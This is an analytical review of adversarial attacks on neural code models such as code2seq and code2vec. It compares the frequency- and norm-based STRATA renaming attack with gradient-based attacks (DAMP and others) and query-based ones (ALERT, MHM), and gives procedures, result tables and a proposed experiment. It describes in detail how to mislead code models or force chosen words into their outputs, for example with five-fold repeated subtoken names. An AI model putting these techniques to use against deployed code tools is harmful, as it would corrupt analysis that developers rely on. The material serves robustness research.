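In code2seq, the subtokens with the longest embedding vectors are common, though not the most common, and they are the same for every method. An attacker can therefore rank subtokens once, by counting them in a large body of code, and choose replacement names for any method from the top of the ranking. Springer and colleagues based STRATA (Simple TRAined Token Attack) on this idea.

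### The procedure

The attacker starts by making a list:

1. Split the identifiers in the model's training code into subtokens, and count how often each subtoken occurs.
2. Keep the n most frequent. For the model trained on Java-large, n is 10,000 out of 180,355 subtokens.

Every method then gets the same treatment:

1. Pick one of its local variables at random.
2. Draw from the list at random, and build a new name that does not clash with any name already in the method.
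3. Rename the variable wherever it occurs.

This is the black-box version. In the white-box version, the attacker instead lists the n subtokens whose vectors in the embedding table have the largest L2 norm. The other steps stay the same.

The attacker makes one draw per method and never checks the model's output. The published scores are therefore averages over randomly chosen variables and subtokens. An attacker who tried several names on each method and kept the most harmful one would do more damage, but would have to query the model for each name.

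### One subtoken or five

code2seq adds up the embeddings of at most five subtokens, so a name with five subtokens can have a longer vector than a name with one. Springer and colleagues compare three ways to build the name:

| Strategy | How to build the name | Example | Length of the name's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| single | one subtoken | `identify` | r |
| 5-diff | five separate draws, joined | `missionConcatWeldCombatOutliers` | about 2.2r |
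| 5-same | one subtoken, five times | `identifyIdentifyIdentifyIdentifyIdentify` | 5r |

The last column assumes that every subtoken's embedding has the same length r. The squared length of a sum of five vectors is

‖v₁ + … + v₅‖² = Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ vᵢ · vⱼ

The first term is 5r². The second term adds up ten dot products, one for each pair. If the five vectors point in unrelated directions, the dot products are close to zero, and the length of the sum is about √5 · r, or 2.2r. With 128 numbers per embedding, chance alignments usually leave the length between 2.1r and 2.4r. If the five vectors are identical, each dot product is r², so the squared length is 5r² + 20r² = 25r² and the length is 5r, the maximum for five vectors of length r.

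The capitals in the repeated name matter because code2seq splits identifiers at capitals and underscores. Without them, it would treat `identifyidentify` as a single subtoken, probably one it had never seen.

The added length makes the name look stranger. Springer and colleagues judge that the single attack changes the meaning of the code least and the 5-same attack most, and they concede that their strongest attack is also the least realistic. They call this ranking subjective and did not ask programmers about it. A reviewer would surely notice a variable called `identifyIdentifyIdentifyIdentifyIdentify`, though an automated pipeline might not.

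### What the renaming does to F1

Springer and colleagues attacked three code2seq models, each trained on a different Java dataset, and tested them all on the roughly 40,000 methods in the Java-small test set that have a local variable. As a control, they also drew subtokens from the model's whole vocabulary. The table gives subtoken F1.

| Source of the subtokens | Strategy | Java-small model | Java-medium model | Java-large model |
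|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 0.369 | 0.564 | 0.608 |
| Whole vocabulary | single | 0.381 | 0.548 | 0.536 |
| Whole vocabulary | 5-diff | 0.350 | 0.531 | 0.547 |
| Whole vocabulary | 5-same | 0.310 | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| Most frequent | single | 0.372 | 0.513 | 0.548 |
| Most frequent | 5-diff | 0.284 | 0.385 | 0.427 |
| Most frequent | 5-same | 0.231 | 0.345 | 0.388 |
| Largest norm | single | 0.362 | 0.513 | 0.542 |
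| Largest norm | 5-diff | 0.263 | 0.416 | 0.396 |
| Largest norm | 5-same | 0.214 | 0.375 | 0.360 |

Repeating a frequent subtoken five times lowers F1 by 36% to 39% on all three models. The 42% drop in the paper's abstract is the white-box result on the Java-small model, where F1 falls from 0.369 to 0.214.

Choosing subtokens by their corpus counts accounts for a little less than half of the attack's effect on the Java-large model. An arbitrary subtoken repeated five times lowers F1 by 0.120, and a frequent one lowers it by 0.220.

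With a single subtoken, ranking by frequency does not help the attack on that model. Frequent subtokens give a score of 0.548 and arbitrary ones 0.536, so the frequent ones are slightly worse as an attack. One high-norm subtoken (0.542) and five different arbitrary ones (0.547) score almost the same. The four scores are probably so close because each attack does little more than remove the old name, which lowers the model's score by about 0.065. The new name does further harm only when its vector is long, which requires both a well-trained subtoken and several copies of it or other subtokens that add to its vector.

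The Java-medium model fits this account less well, because a single frequent subtoken gives an F1 of 0.513 and an arbitrary one 0.548. On the Java-small model, replacing a name with one arbitrary subtoken raises F1 from 0.369 to 0.381. Springer and colleagues did not expect this, and suggest that the small model relies less on variable names than the larger two. It was trained on only nine projects, so it may also have learned associations that mislead it on a new project.

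In the table, frequency beats norm on the Java-medium model, 0.345 against 0.375, even though frequency is meant to approximate norm. Springer and colleagues report the same two attacks again in their cross-dataset tests, where the scores are almost exactly reversed, with 0.377 for frequency and 0.349 for norm. The other repeated scores differ by at most 0.004, so someone probably swapped two labels in one of the tables. If the later figures are right, norm, the white-box attack, is stronger on all three models.

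On the Java-large model, 5-same also changes most predictions, with rates of 84.5% for frequent subtokens, 86.3% for high-norm ones and 77.3% for arbitrary ones. Springer and colleagues compare these with the 47% that Rabin and Alipour found when they renamed a variable to something like `var0`. The two experiments used different test methods, but the gap is wide enough to show that repeating a subtoken five times in a name disturbs code2seq far more than an ordinary renaming does, even when the subtoken is arbitrary.

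All these scores describe methods from a single project, because Java-small's test set contains only one. Even with 40,000 methods, that project's naming habits could make the attack look stronger or weaker than it would be elsewhere.

### The cutoff, and what "black-box" means here

The list can be too short or too long. If n is 100, much of the list consists of subtokens like `get`, `set` and `string`, whose embeddings are short because they occur everywhere. If n is 100,000, most of the list consists of subtokens that code2seq has hardly trained. Springer and colleagues chose these cutoffs:

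| Training data | Subtokens in the vocabulary | n by frequency | n by norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 71,766 | 1,800 (2.5%) | 1,000 (1.4%) |
| Java-medium | 181,125 | 3,000 (1.7%) | 3,000 (1.7%) |
| Java-large | 180,355 | 10,000 (5.5%) | 6,000 (3.3%) |

To choose n, the researchers attacked the test methods with many values, measured the model's F1 each time, and kept the value that gave the lowest score. This qualifies the claim that the attack needs only corpus counts, because testing each value means running the attacked model on about 40,000 methods and comparing its answers with the methods' real names. Testing ten values would take about 400,000 queries, enough to try several names on each method directly.

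Whether the sweep counts as black-box depends on the definition. Duan and colleagues, whose 2026 attack queries the model throughout, let a black-box attacker see the model's outputs and use public code corpora, parsers, identifier embeddings and off-the-shelf language models. The attacker may not see parameters, gradients or private training data. They note that anyone running the benchmark has the correct labels, and that they aim to test robustness under controlled conditions, not to show that someone could attack a real service without labels. The sweep is black-box by this definition, though it assumes an attacker with more than a table of word counts.

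The tuning also used the same methods as the final scores, which normally inflates results. The bias is probably small, since the sweep fits only one number per model to 40,000 methods. Access is a larger concern, which the cross-dataset tests partly address.

### Counts from another corpus

An attacker may not know what code a model trained on, so Springer and colleagues tried lists of names from a different dataset. The attacker trains a surrogate, a separate code2seq model, on whatever code is available in the same language. They then take the cutoff from the surrogate, along with either the counts from its training data or the norms from its embedding table, and use the resulting names against the real target.

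The table gives F1 for every combination under 5-same. Entries where the list comes from the attacked model's own dataset involve no transfer.

| Attacked model | Ranking | List from Java-small | List from Java-medium | List from Java-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | frequency | 0.235 | 0.248 | 0.279 |
| Java-small | norm | 0.214 | 0.253 | 0.290 |
| Java-medium | frequency | 0.381 | 0.377 | 0.417 |
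| Java-medium | norm | 0.359 | 0.349 | 0.433 |
| Java-large | frequency | 0.397 | 0.392 | 0.387 |
| Java-large | norm | 0.373 | 0.361 | 0.358 |

Name lists from another dataset are always weaker than those from the model's own, but most come close. Against the Java-large model, counts from Java-small, which has less than a twentieth as many methods, give 0.397 instead of 0.387. Those counts came with a cutoff n of 1,800 instead of 10,000, so the exact value of n can't matter much for this model. That makes the tuning on test methods less worrying.

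Transfer from Java-large to Java-small works less well than the reverse. The top 10,000 subtokens of Java-large give a score of 0.279 against the Java-small model, whose own top 1,800 give 0.235. Training moved only about 7,000 of the small model's embeddings far from their starting values, so the model has barely learned at least 3,000 of the 10,000 borrowed names. The norm ranking gives 0.290, not much better than the 0.310 from an arbitrary subtoken.

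Norms and counts each give the lower F1 in three of the six combinations in Springer and colleagues' table where the list comes from a different dataset, although the paper concludes that norms transfer better. Norms consistently do better when the list comes from a smaller dataset than the attacked model's, and counts do better when it comes from a larger one. A plausible reason is that a long embedding in a big model can belong to a fairly uncommon but informative subtoken, and a small model was trained on too few examples of it. An attacker who knows nothing about the target's training data gains no clear advantage from training a surrogate to read its norms, although a surrogate may still help to set the cutoff.

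These tests are easier for the attacker than a real attack would be. The surrogates' cutoffs (1,800, 3,000 and 10,000) come from the sweeps, so the real names of the test methods still influenced the lists, even when the attacked model did not. Alon and colleagues drew both Java-medium and Java-large from GitHub's top-starred Java projects, so many projects are probably in both, although Springer and colleagues call the three datasets non-overlapping. Java-small's test project could also be among the larger models' training projects, which would inflate their scores before the attack.

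Springer and colleagues expect most Java corpora to have similar subtoken counts, just as most English corpora have similar word counts. This is reasonable for open-source projects. Code from a company with its own naming rules could have different counts, and they did not test any.

### Putting a chosen word into the prediction

In a targeted STRATA attack, the attacker picks the subtoken that should appear in the output, repeats it five times, and uses the result as the variable's name. Building the name doesn't require the list, which is useful only for predicting which targets are likely to work. Springer and colleagues measured this by drawing targets from the frequent subtokens, the high-norm subtokens or the whole vocabulary. The table gives the percentage of attacks in which the target appeared somewhere in the predicted name.

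| Model | Frequent targets | High-norm targets | Arbitrary targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 52.8% | 58.7% | 2.1% |
| Java-medium | 39.1% | 43.8% | 1.4% |
| Java-large | 35.6% | 37.1% | 3.9% |

On the Java-large model, attacks succeed nine times as often with a frequent target as with an arbitrary one. Frequency probably helps in two ways. code2seq learns to output a subtoken it reads only if that subtoken is common in both the inputs and outputs of its training data. A frequent subtoken also has an input embedding with a larger norm, so inserting it has a stronger effect on the output.

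Part of the gap has a simpler cause, the decoder's limited vocabulary. Under code2seq's default settings, the decoder can output at most 27,000 different subtokens, while the Java-large model reads 180,355. If Springer and colleagues kept that limit, at least 85% of arbitrary targets could never appear in a prediction, whatever name the attacker used. In that case, the 3.9% would be weak evidence of how hard it is to force a rare word that the decoder can output.

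Success also varies widely among high-norm targets. In a sample of 16 on the Java-large model, the rate was 16.4% for `ixor`, 23.9% for `thursday` and more than 60% for the easiest target. Renaming a local variable can therefore put a word like "thursday" into the prediction even though it is irrelevant to most methods.

An attacker who needs one particular word can use the counts to tell in advance whether its odds are poor, but not to improve them. A variable name that tends to accompany the target word might work better than the word itself, but finding such names requires a different count.

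### Counting how often a name goes with a label

Yefet and colleagues used a statistic of this sort as a baseline for DAMP, their gradient-based attack. They attacked code2vec, which treats a whole name as one symbol and a whole method name as one label. For a target label y and a variable name v, they compute

score(y, v) = #(y, v) / #(v)

where #(v) is the number of times v occurs in the training set, and #(y, v) is the number of those occurrences that are in methods labelled y. The attacker renames the variable to the name with the highest score, and tries the next-highest names if that fails. They call the rule TFIDF, after a formula from document search that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one document and rare in the others. The rule itself is simpler than that formula. It estimates the probability that a method is called y, given that v occurs in it.

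Suppose that the target label is `size` and that a corpus contains these names, with invented counts:

| Variable name | All occurrences | Occurrences in methods called `size` | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count` | 50,000 | 2,000 | 0.04 |
| `elements` | 8,000 | 1,200 | 0.15 |
| `sz` | 400 | 120 | 0.30 |
| `nodeTally2` | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

`nodeTally2` has the highest score, although it occurs only once in the corpus. `sz` seems the better choice, since its 120 occurrences under the label `size` are real evidence of a link, and training has had 400 occasions to adjust its code2vec embedding. `count` occurs most often under the label but has the lowest score, because it occurs in so many other methods.

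The score favours rare names because a name that occurs once can only score 0 or 1. If 1,000 such names each had a 1% chance of appearing in a method called `size`, about ten would score 1.00 by luck and rank above every name with a real but imperfect link to the label. code2vec's vocabulary of 1.3 million names may leave out names that occur only once, but names that occur three or four times cause the same problem.

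A simple correction is to add a constant to the denominator. With 100 added, `nodeTally2` falls to 0.01, `count` stays at 0.04, `elements` scores 0.15 and `sz` 0.24, so `sz` ranks first. Limiting the candidates to common names would have a similar effect. Yefet and colleagues' released code limits the attacker to 100,000 names, which would help if those are the most common ones.

Even without a correction, the rule works for some labels. The table gives the percentage of correctly labelled methods for which Yefet and colleagues used the rule to make the model predict exactly the target label. For the last column, they added an unused variable with the chosen name at the end of the method and left the existing names unchanged.

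| Target label | Renamed variable | Added unused variable |
|---|---|---|
| mergeFrom | 91.0% | 70.7% |
| run | 59.1% | 37.1% |
| value | 28.2% | 1.8% |
| init | 25.7% | 3.3% |
| size | 22.1% | 1.0% |
| remove | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| load | 14.5% | 2.8% |
| add | 13.3% | 4.7% |
| clear | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| isEmpty | 1.9% | 0.3% |

The average for renaming is 28%, but two labels account for more than half of it. mergeFrom is a standard method in code generated by Google's Protocol Buffers tool, and generated code reuses the same variable names. Some names are therefore probably both frequent and almost exclusive to mergeFrom, the only case where a high score is trustworthy. A method called isEmpty is often a single return statement with no variables, so there is little to count. For that label, naming the variable `isEmpty` worked better, at 11.4%.

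When any wrong label would do, the rule did worse than choosing names at random from the training vocabulary. The rule left 53.5% of code2vec's correct predictions intact, compared with 34.1% for random names. This result is hard to interpret because the rule needs a target label, and the paper's description of the baselines doesn't specify which label it used in an untargeted attack. The rarity of the chosen names can't fully explain the result, because a random draw from 1.3 million names also produces mostly rare ones. Perhaps the top candidates for one label all shift the prediction in the same direction, so when the first fails the others tend to fail too, whereas random names shift it in different directions.

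STRATA's count favours subtokens that the model has learned well but doesn't account for what they indicate, so it works well for causing errors in general but poorly for causing a specific one. The TFIDF rule measures what a name indicates but doesn't account for whether the name is common enough for the model to have learned it. Scoring only names above a minimum frequency could combine the two. The TFIDF rule also needs a corpus in which every method still has its name, while STRATA can count subtokens in any code.

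### Names from a corpus and language models

The ranking already failed on a BiLSTM, so it would be unwise to expect it to work on a Transformer without a test.

Attacks on pre-trained Transformers usually build their lists of names differently. *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, a 2025 benchmark by Wen, Hu and colleagues, compares candidates whose embeddings are close to the original name's, candidates that keep the embedding of the whole program close to the original's, and randomly generated names. The aim is a replacement that looks natural in context. All the attacks in the benchmark then run the model to search for the best candidate. STRATA ignores the old name, which is why one list can serve every method and why the results look odd.

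A corpus can still supply harmful names without any queries. To test misleading names, Shen and colleagues take the names from another function, chosen at random, and match them by type and order of appearance. They do not check that the two functions are unrelated, so some borrowed names fit by accident, and they do not select names for their effect on any model. The models they tested nevertheless generally did worse, and their outputs often moved towards the meanings the borrowed names suggested. But this experiment renamed far more than one local variable, and the borrowed names formed a consistent set suggesting the same wrong purpose, which a list of frequent subtokens can't provide.

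## Are frequency-based attacks stronger than gradient-based ones?

In 2020, Springer and colleagues claimed that STRATA beats gradient-based attacks while using less information and less computation. It does use less computation, but whether it is stronger depends mostly on how long the new name may be and which methods are included in the score. When the names are of equal length, gradient-based attacks are stronger in the published results.

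### Two versions of one comparison

Springer and colleagues compared STRATA with four gradient-based code2seq attacks by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. The two groups trained separate models, which had F1 scores of 0.369 and 0.414 without an attack, so the table gives each model's F1 under attack as a percentage of its unattacked F1. STRATA always renames a variable to one subtoken repeated five times.

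| Attack | Methods scored | F1, % of unattacked score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, local variable renamed | all | 93.9% |
| Gradient, try-catch block inserted | all | 81.2% |
| Gradient, print statement inserted | all | 75.3% |
| Gradient, worst of all eight edits | all | 59.4% |
| STRATA by frequency, 2020 version | with a local variable | 62.6% |
| STRATA by norm, 2020 version | with a local variable | 58.0% |
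| STRATA by frequency, 2021 version | all | 77.2% |
| STRATA by norm, 2021 version | all | 74.4% |

The 2020 version of the STRATA paper left out methods without a local variable, because STRATA can't change them. The figures for gradient-based attacks include such methods, which makes those attacks look weaker, since a method that an attack can't change keeps its score. The 2021 version put these methods back, and STRATA's advantage shrank.

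A rough calculation suggests that the test set explains almost the whole change. About 70% of the Java-small test methods have a local variable, and the norm version lowered F1 by 0.155 on those, or 0.109 averaged over all methods. If the unattacked score on the full set is about 0.414, as it is for the other group's model, the norm version leaves 74% of it and the frequency version leaves 77%. F1 isn't exactly an average over methods, so the close match is partly luck.

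In 2020, the norm-based version of STRATA seemed to match an attacker who could choose among all eight edits, with 58.0% against 59.4%. On the full test set, it is 15 points behind that attacker and barely ahead of gradient-chosen print statements. The frequency-based version, the one that needs no access to the model's parameters, is slightly behind the print statements.

The full test set is suited to measuring how much damage an attacker can do overall, because a print statement can go into any method. To measure how well an attack chooses names, it makes more sense to score only the methods that have a name to change, and to compare STRATA only with gradient-based renaming. On the full set, the loss from STRATA is still about four times the loss from gradient-based renaming.

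### One word against five copies

The attacks behind that fourfold advantage used names of different lengths. Ramakrishnan and colleagues replace a variable's name with one word from the model's vocabulary. For code2seq this vocabulary consists of subtokens, so the new name is presumably a single subtoken. STRATA's best results come from names of five subtokens.

The next table compares the renaming attacks using only methods with a local variable and models trained on Java-small. The gradient figure is an estimate that assumes the whole loss of 0.025 came from the 70% of methods that have a local variable.

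| New name | F1, % of unattacked score |
|---|---|
| One frequent subtoken | 101% |
| One high-norm subtoken | 98% |
| One word chosen by gradient (estimate) | 90% |
| One arbitrary subtoken, five times | 84% |
| One frequent subtoken, five times | 63% |
| One high-norm subtoken, five times | 58% |

When the new name is a single subtoken, gradient-based renaming does clearly more damage than either of STRATA's rankings. But repeating an arbitrary subtoken five times does more damage than the single subtoken chosen by the gradient. Much of STRATA's lead over gradient-based renaming therefore comes from repetition, although the ranking adds a good deal when the name is long.

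The comparison might come out differently on larger models. One frequent subtoken lowered F1 by 9% on the Java-medium model and 10% on the Java-large model, about as much as the gradient-based attack did on the small one. But there are no gradient-based results for the two larger models to compare with these.

A gradient-based attacker could also repeat a subtoken, at no extra cost. code2seq adds up the embeddings of a name's subtokens, so for a name made of w₁ to w₅ the estimated change in the loss, apart from a constant for removing the old name, is

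E(w₁)·g + E(w₂)·g + … + E(w₅)·g

where g is the gradient with respect to the variable's embedding, as before. Each term depends on one subtoken, so whichever subtoken makes one term largest makes all five largest. The best five-part name by this estimate is therefore the best single subtoken written five times.

The attacker could also use the gradient to choose from STRATA's list. Suppose the 1,800 frequent subtokens for the Java-small model have embeddings of equal length that point in unrelated directions. A subtoken drawn at random from the list typically has a cosine with g of about 0.09 in magnitude, with the wrong sign half the time. The best of the 1,800 would have a cosine of about 0.3 with the right sign. By the linear estimate, that name should have more than three times the effect of a typical random draw. The estimate is least reliable for long vectors, so the real gain could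 be much smaller, and the attacker would want to run the model on a few of the top candidates before choosing one.

### Training data, tuning and number of tries

The two experiments also used different amounts of training data, which affects the comparison. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on a subset of 150,000 examples, while Java-small has about 700,000. Expressing results as percentages of each model's own score corrects for the different starting points, but a model trained on less code may also rely on names to a different degree. This can change an attack's effect. Among the three models that Springer and colleagues trained, one arbitrary new subtoken slightly helped the smallest and hurt the largest.

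Tuning favoured STRATA slightly, since Springer and colleagues set its cutoff on the test methods and the gradient attack had nothing comparable to tune.

Neither attack checked whether its new name fooled the model, so the comparison is fair. But the gradient-based attack is a weak one, since DAMP runs the model on up to six names. More gradient steps would not have helped much, because Srikant and colleagues found that the one-step attack gained almost nothing from extra iterations on their model. Any improvement would have to come from testing several candidate names or choosing the variable more carefully.

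### Both attacks on the same model

Springer and colleagues also ran both attacks on the same code2seq model, so the comparison doesn't depend on separately trained models. They repeated the test on a version of the model adversarially trained on gradient-based attacks. The figures are F1 scores.

| Model | No attack | Gradient-based attack | STRATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.363 | 0.243 | 0.212 |
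| Adversarial training on gradient attacks | 0.367 | 0.342 | 0.240 |

On the ordinary model, STRATA lowers F1 by 0.031 more than the gradient-based attack does. This is the best evidence that it beats gradient-based attacks, but it is unclear which edits the gradient-based attack could make. Springer and colleagues call its changes token replacement, which suggests renaming. Yet it lowered F1 by 0.120, almost five times the 0.025 that Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured for renaming a local variable. Counting only methods with a local variable would raise that 0.025 only to about 0.036. The F1 after the attack, 0.243, is also very close to the 0.246 that Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported for all eight of their edits together.

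The match with 0.246 could be a coincidence, because the two unattacked scores differ. The gradient-based attack left 67% of the unattacked score here, between the 75.3% for print statements and the 59.4% for all eight edits. Either way, the result looks much more like that of an attack allowed to insert statements than one that renames a variable.

If the attacker did have all eight edits, STRATA's result is impressive, because it did more harm by renaming one variable. If the attack only renamed variables, gradient-based renaming is far stronger than it appears from the 93.9% in the first comparison, and most of STRATA's apparent lead there is an artefact.

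The STRATA column in the shared test probably reports the norm version, which reads the model's embedding table. Its score of 0.212 is almost the same as the 0.214 that the norm version scored on the Java-small model, while the frequency version scored 0.231. The frequency version would have scored about 0.23 in the shared test, only slightly better for the attacker than the gradient-based attack's 0.243. The unattacked score of 0.363 suggests that the test again left out methods without a local variable.

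The second row shows that training on the gradient-based attack gives little protection against STRATA. It removed about 79% of the loss from the gradient-based attack but only 16% of the loss from STRATA. A likely reason is that gradient-chosen words are short names, so the training never included a name vector five times the usual length. The row doesn't show which attack is stronger, because the model was trained on only one of them. A fair comparison would also require training a model on STRATA's names and then attacking it with the gradient.

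### Counts against gradients on code2vec

On code2vec, the gradient-based attack was much stronger when any wrong prediction counted as a success. Yefet and colleagues compared DAMP, which uses gradients, with their TFIDF rule, which picks the variable name most strongly associated with a label in the training code. When the attacker renamed a variable, code2vec kept 6.0% of its correct predictions under DAMP and 53.5% under the TFIDF rule. When the attacker added an unused variable instead, it kept 21.8% and 84.0%.

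This is weak evidence about STRATA. The TFIDF rule also did worse than random names, so it is a poor stand-in for a frequency-based attack designed to cause errors of any kind. STRATA's most effective trick would also fail on code2vec, which has one embedding for each whole name. `identifyIdentifyIdentifyIdentifyIdentify` would almost certainly be outside the model's vocabulary and have no vector of its own, so an attacker would have to use single common names instead.

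When the attacker wanted a particular label, the contest was closer. The TFIDF rule beat DAMP on four of the ten labels:

| Target label | TFIDF rule | DAMP |
|---|---|---|
| run | 59.1% | 48.5% |
| value | 28.2% | 23.3% |
| mergeFrom | 91.0% | 89.6% |
| size | 22.1% | 21.7% |

Only the difference for `run` is large. On the other six labels, DAMP won by 6 to 30 points. An attacker who knew in advance which of the two attacks would do better on each label would succeed 40.3% of the time on average, compared with 38.5% for DAMP alone.

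The result for run still shows that DAMP's search missed good names, because both attacks had the same number of tries and could use names from the training code. DAMP's success rates come from six tries, and Yefet and colleagues say that increasing the search's width and depth could raise them.

The count-based rule also used much less information, since it ignored the model's parameters. For `run`, a table of which names occur in which methods was still more useful than the exact gradient.

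### What each attack needs

The attacks differ more in the computation they need than in strength. In the table, a gradient pass runs the model forwards and then backwards to get the gradient, and a run is one ordinary prediction. The counts of both follow from how each attack works.

| Attack | What the attacker must have | Work for each method | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATA by frequency | subtoken counts from the training code or similar code | none on the model | seconds for 20,000 methods, without a GPU |
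| STRATA by norm | the embedding table of the model or of a surrogate | none on the model | the same |
| TFIDF rule of Yefet and colleagues | counts of each variable name under each method name | up to 6 runs | table lookups, plus the runs |
| DAMP | all parameters, and the correct or wanted label | up to 3 gradient passes and 6 runs | a few seconds per method at most |
| Renaming by Ramakrishnan and colleagues | all parameters, and the correct name | 1 gradient pass | hours for 20,000 methods, without a GPU |
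| Best attack of Srikant and colleagues | all parameters, and the correct name | at least 30 gradient passes | about 30 times the work of the single pass |

Springer and colleagues timed STRATA and the gradient-based attack on the same machine, which had 24 processor cores and no GPU. STRATA took less than five minutes to mark the local variables in the code, then produced its 20,000 examples within seconds. The gradient-based attack took several hours. The gap would be smaller on a GPU, which gradient methods normally use and which Ramakrishnan and colleagues used for their timings. But STRATA would be faster on any hardware, because it never runs the model.

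The difference in speed doesn't matter to someone attacking one method, because the gradient-based attack takes only 0.36 seconds per method (two hours for 20,000). It matters for adversarial training, which needs attacked versions of the whole training set. At that rate, attacking the 700,000 methods of Java-small would take 70 hours, while STRATA would need a few minutes. If training repeats the attack as the model changes, the gradient-based attack takes another 70 hours each time, while STRATA can reuse its frequency list because the list depends only on the corpus.

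The STRATA rows don't count the sweep that an attacker has to run on either the target or a surrogate to set the cutoff.

The gap in required knowledge is also narrower than it appears in the table, because a gradient-based attacker can use a surrogate too. *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (2023) describes running Srikant and colleagues' attack on a small seq2seq model to which the attacker has full access, then using the altered programs to attack large language models.

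It is hard to compare how well the two kinds of attack transfer because they were tested differently. STRATA's names worked on code2seq models trained on different data. Yefet and colleagues looked for transfer between different architectures trained on the same data and found no significant evidence of it. Moving to a new architecture is probably the harder test, and STRATA failed a version of it on the BiLSTM.

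### Later work

No later study appears to have run a corpus-count attack and a gradient-based attack on the same model. The closest thing to a replication covers only the gradient-based attack. Srikant and colleagues reproduced the F1 results of Ramakrishnan and colleagues on a seq2seq model, then improved on the attack. On functions that the model had named perfectly, changing one site lowered F1 from 100 to 78.2 with the original attack and to 69.5 with the best improved version. With five sites, F1 fell to 59.5 and 47.9. The gradient-based attack that STRATA was compared with in 2020 was therefore soon surpassed.

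Una-May O'Reilly is an author of both papers, but they don't use any of the same models. Srikant and colleagues expected their attack to work on code2seq as well, but left testing this for later because their code was in PyTorch and the original code2seq was in TensorFlow. Their tables include a random baseline but no frequency-based attack.

After that, researchers moved on to Transformers and to attacks that query the model. The 2024 literature review *Security of Language Models for Code* lists code2seq as the only model that STRATA was tested on, and describes a general shift towards black-box attacks. One reason for the shift is that attackers may not have access to a model's parameters. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* assumes they don't, and its baseline is an attack that needs only the model's predictions and its confidence in them.

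Another reason is that researchers began to care about how natural the new names look. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) faults DAMP for not constraining its candidate names, so the chosen ones may be as irrelevant as random names. This is a fair criticism of names like `mstyleids`, though DAMP did far more damage than random renaming. It applies even more strongly to STRATA's five-part names.

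Surveys of related work also tend to list the two families separately. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (2023) puts STRATA with the black-box attacks and DAMP with the white-box ones. It defines black-box attacks as those that query the model's outputs, which STRATA doesn't do when it picks a name.

Gradient-based attacks have shown no clear advantage over other methods on a Transformer. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) reports success rates for attacks on GraphCodeBERT when the model identifies a program's author. CARROT, which uses the gradient to choose among altered programs, succeeded 59.8% of the time, and ALERT, a query-based renaming attack, succeeded 61.5% of the time. An attack that exploits patterns in the structure of the code reached 84.1%. These results cover only one task and one model,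 and neither CARROT nor ALERT uses corpus counts.

The type of edit may matter more than how an attacker chooses names. Gradient-chosen print statements did much more damage to code2seq than gradient-chosen variable names, and Duan and colleagues found something similar on newer models in 2026. On code summarisation, attacks that only rename identifiers did particularly poorly compared with their own attack, which also rewrites a function's structure. They counted how often a summary's BLEU-4, a score based on the sequences of up to four words it shares with a reference, dropped to zero.

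### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would give every attack the same model, the same methods and the same edit. The code2seq models trained on Java-medium or Java-large would be better targets than the Java-small one, because they depend more on names. Several training runs with different random starting values would show how much the results vary by chance. The test methods should come from many projects, with a separate set of projects for choosing STRATA's cutoff.

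For each method, the researchers would pick one local variable at random and have every attack rename that variable. The new name would come from one of five sources:

- a random draw from the whole vocabulary
- a random draw from the most frequent subtokens
- a random draw from the subtokens with the largest norms
- the gradient's top choices from the whole vocabulary
- the gradient's top choices from the list of frequent subtokens

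Each source would supply both single-subtoken names and names that repeat one subtoken five times. Each attack would get either one try or six, keeping the most damaging name when it gets six. Six random draws from STRATA's list may be much stronger than one, but nobody has published the result for six.

The results should include F1 on all methods and on those with a local variable, and the share of correct predictions that each attack breaks. That share would make the code2seq results comparable with DAMP's on code2vec. Repeating the test on a BiLSTM would show whether the gradient-based attack still finds damaging names where the norm ranking doesn't.

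If using the gradient to choose from the frequent list works much better than drawing from it at random, then counting subtokens approximates a gradient-based attack with little compute. If the two work about equally well, the length of the name vector matters but its direction hardly does, at least for causing errors of any kind. The first outcome seems more likely, since a random draw often points the wrong way. With 40,000 methods, checking six names for every source and both lengths takes 2.4 million predictions, about as many as a sweep over 60 cutoff values.

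## How do attackers find names by querying the model?

DAMP needs to run the model on only a few names because it first uses the gradient to rank the whole vocabulary. Query-based attacks use only the model's outputs, so they need better guesses or more queries.

Most of these attacks follow the same loop:

1. Rank the variables by how much the model's output depends on each.
2. Take the top variable and draw up a list of candidate names.
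3. Rename the variable to each candidate in turn, and run the model on each version.
4. Stop if one version fools the model. Otherwise keep the most damaging name and move on to the next variable.

For a method with 5 variables and 30 candidates for each, this takes one run on the original, at least 5 for the ranking and up to 150 for the candidates. Trying every combination would take about 29 million runs, since each variable could keep its own name or take any of the 30 candidates. The loop avoids nearly all of those runs by settling one name before it considers the next, but it can miss two names that only work together.

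### Ranking the variables

ALERT, the attack presented in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, measures influence by hiding a variable. It replaces one occurrence with a marker for an unknown word and records how far the model's confidence in the correct answer y falls:

ISᵢ = M(c)[y] − M(c₋ᵢ)[y]

Here c is the original code and c₋ᵢ is the code with occurrence i hidden. ALERT adds up these scores over all of a variable's occurrences. A variable with five occurrences that each score 0.04 therefore ranks above a variable with one occurrence that scores 0.15.

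RNNS, from *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, tries 16 short stock names for each variable. It ranks the variables by how much the model's output probabilities vary across these names, highest first. The ranking takes 16 queries per variable but doesn't require the correct answer. MHM (2020), the earliest of these attacks, skips the ranking and picks variables at random.

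### Where the candidates come from

MHM is short for Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, after a standard method of random sampling. At each step it draws names at random, usually 30, from a large fixed collection and tests them on the model. It is more likely to accept a name that lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, but it sometimes accepts one that doesn't, which can get it out of a dead end. With the usual limit of 100 steps, it can run the model 3,000 times on one function.

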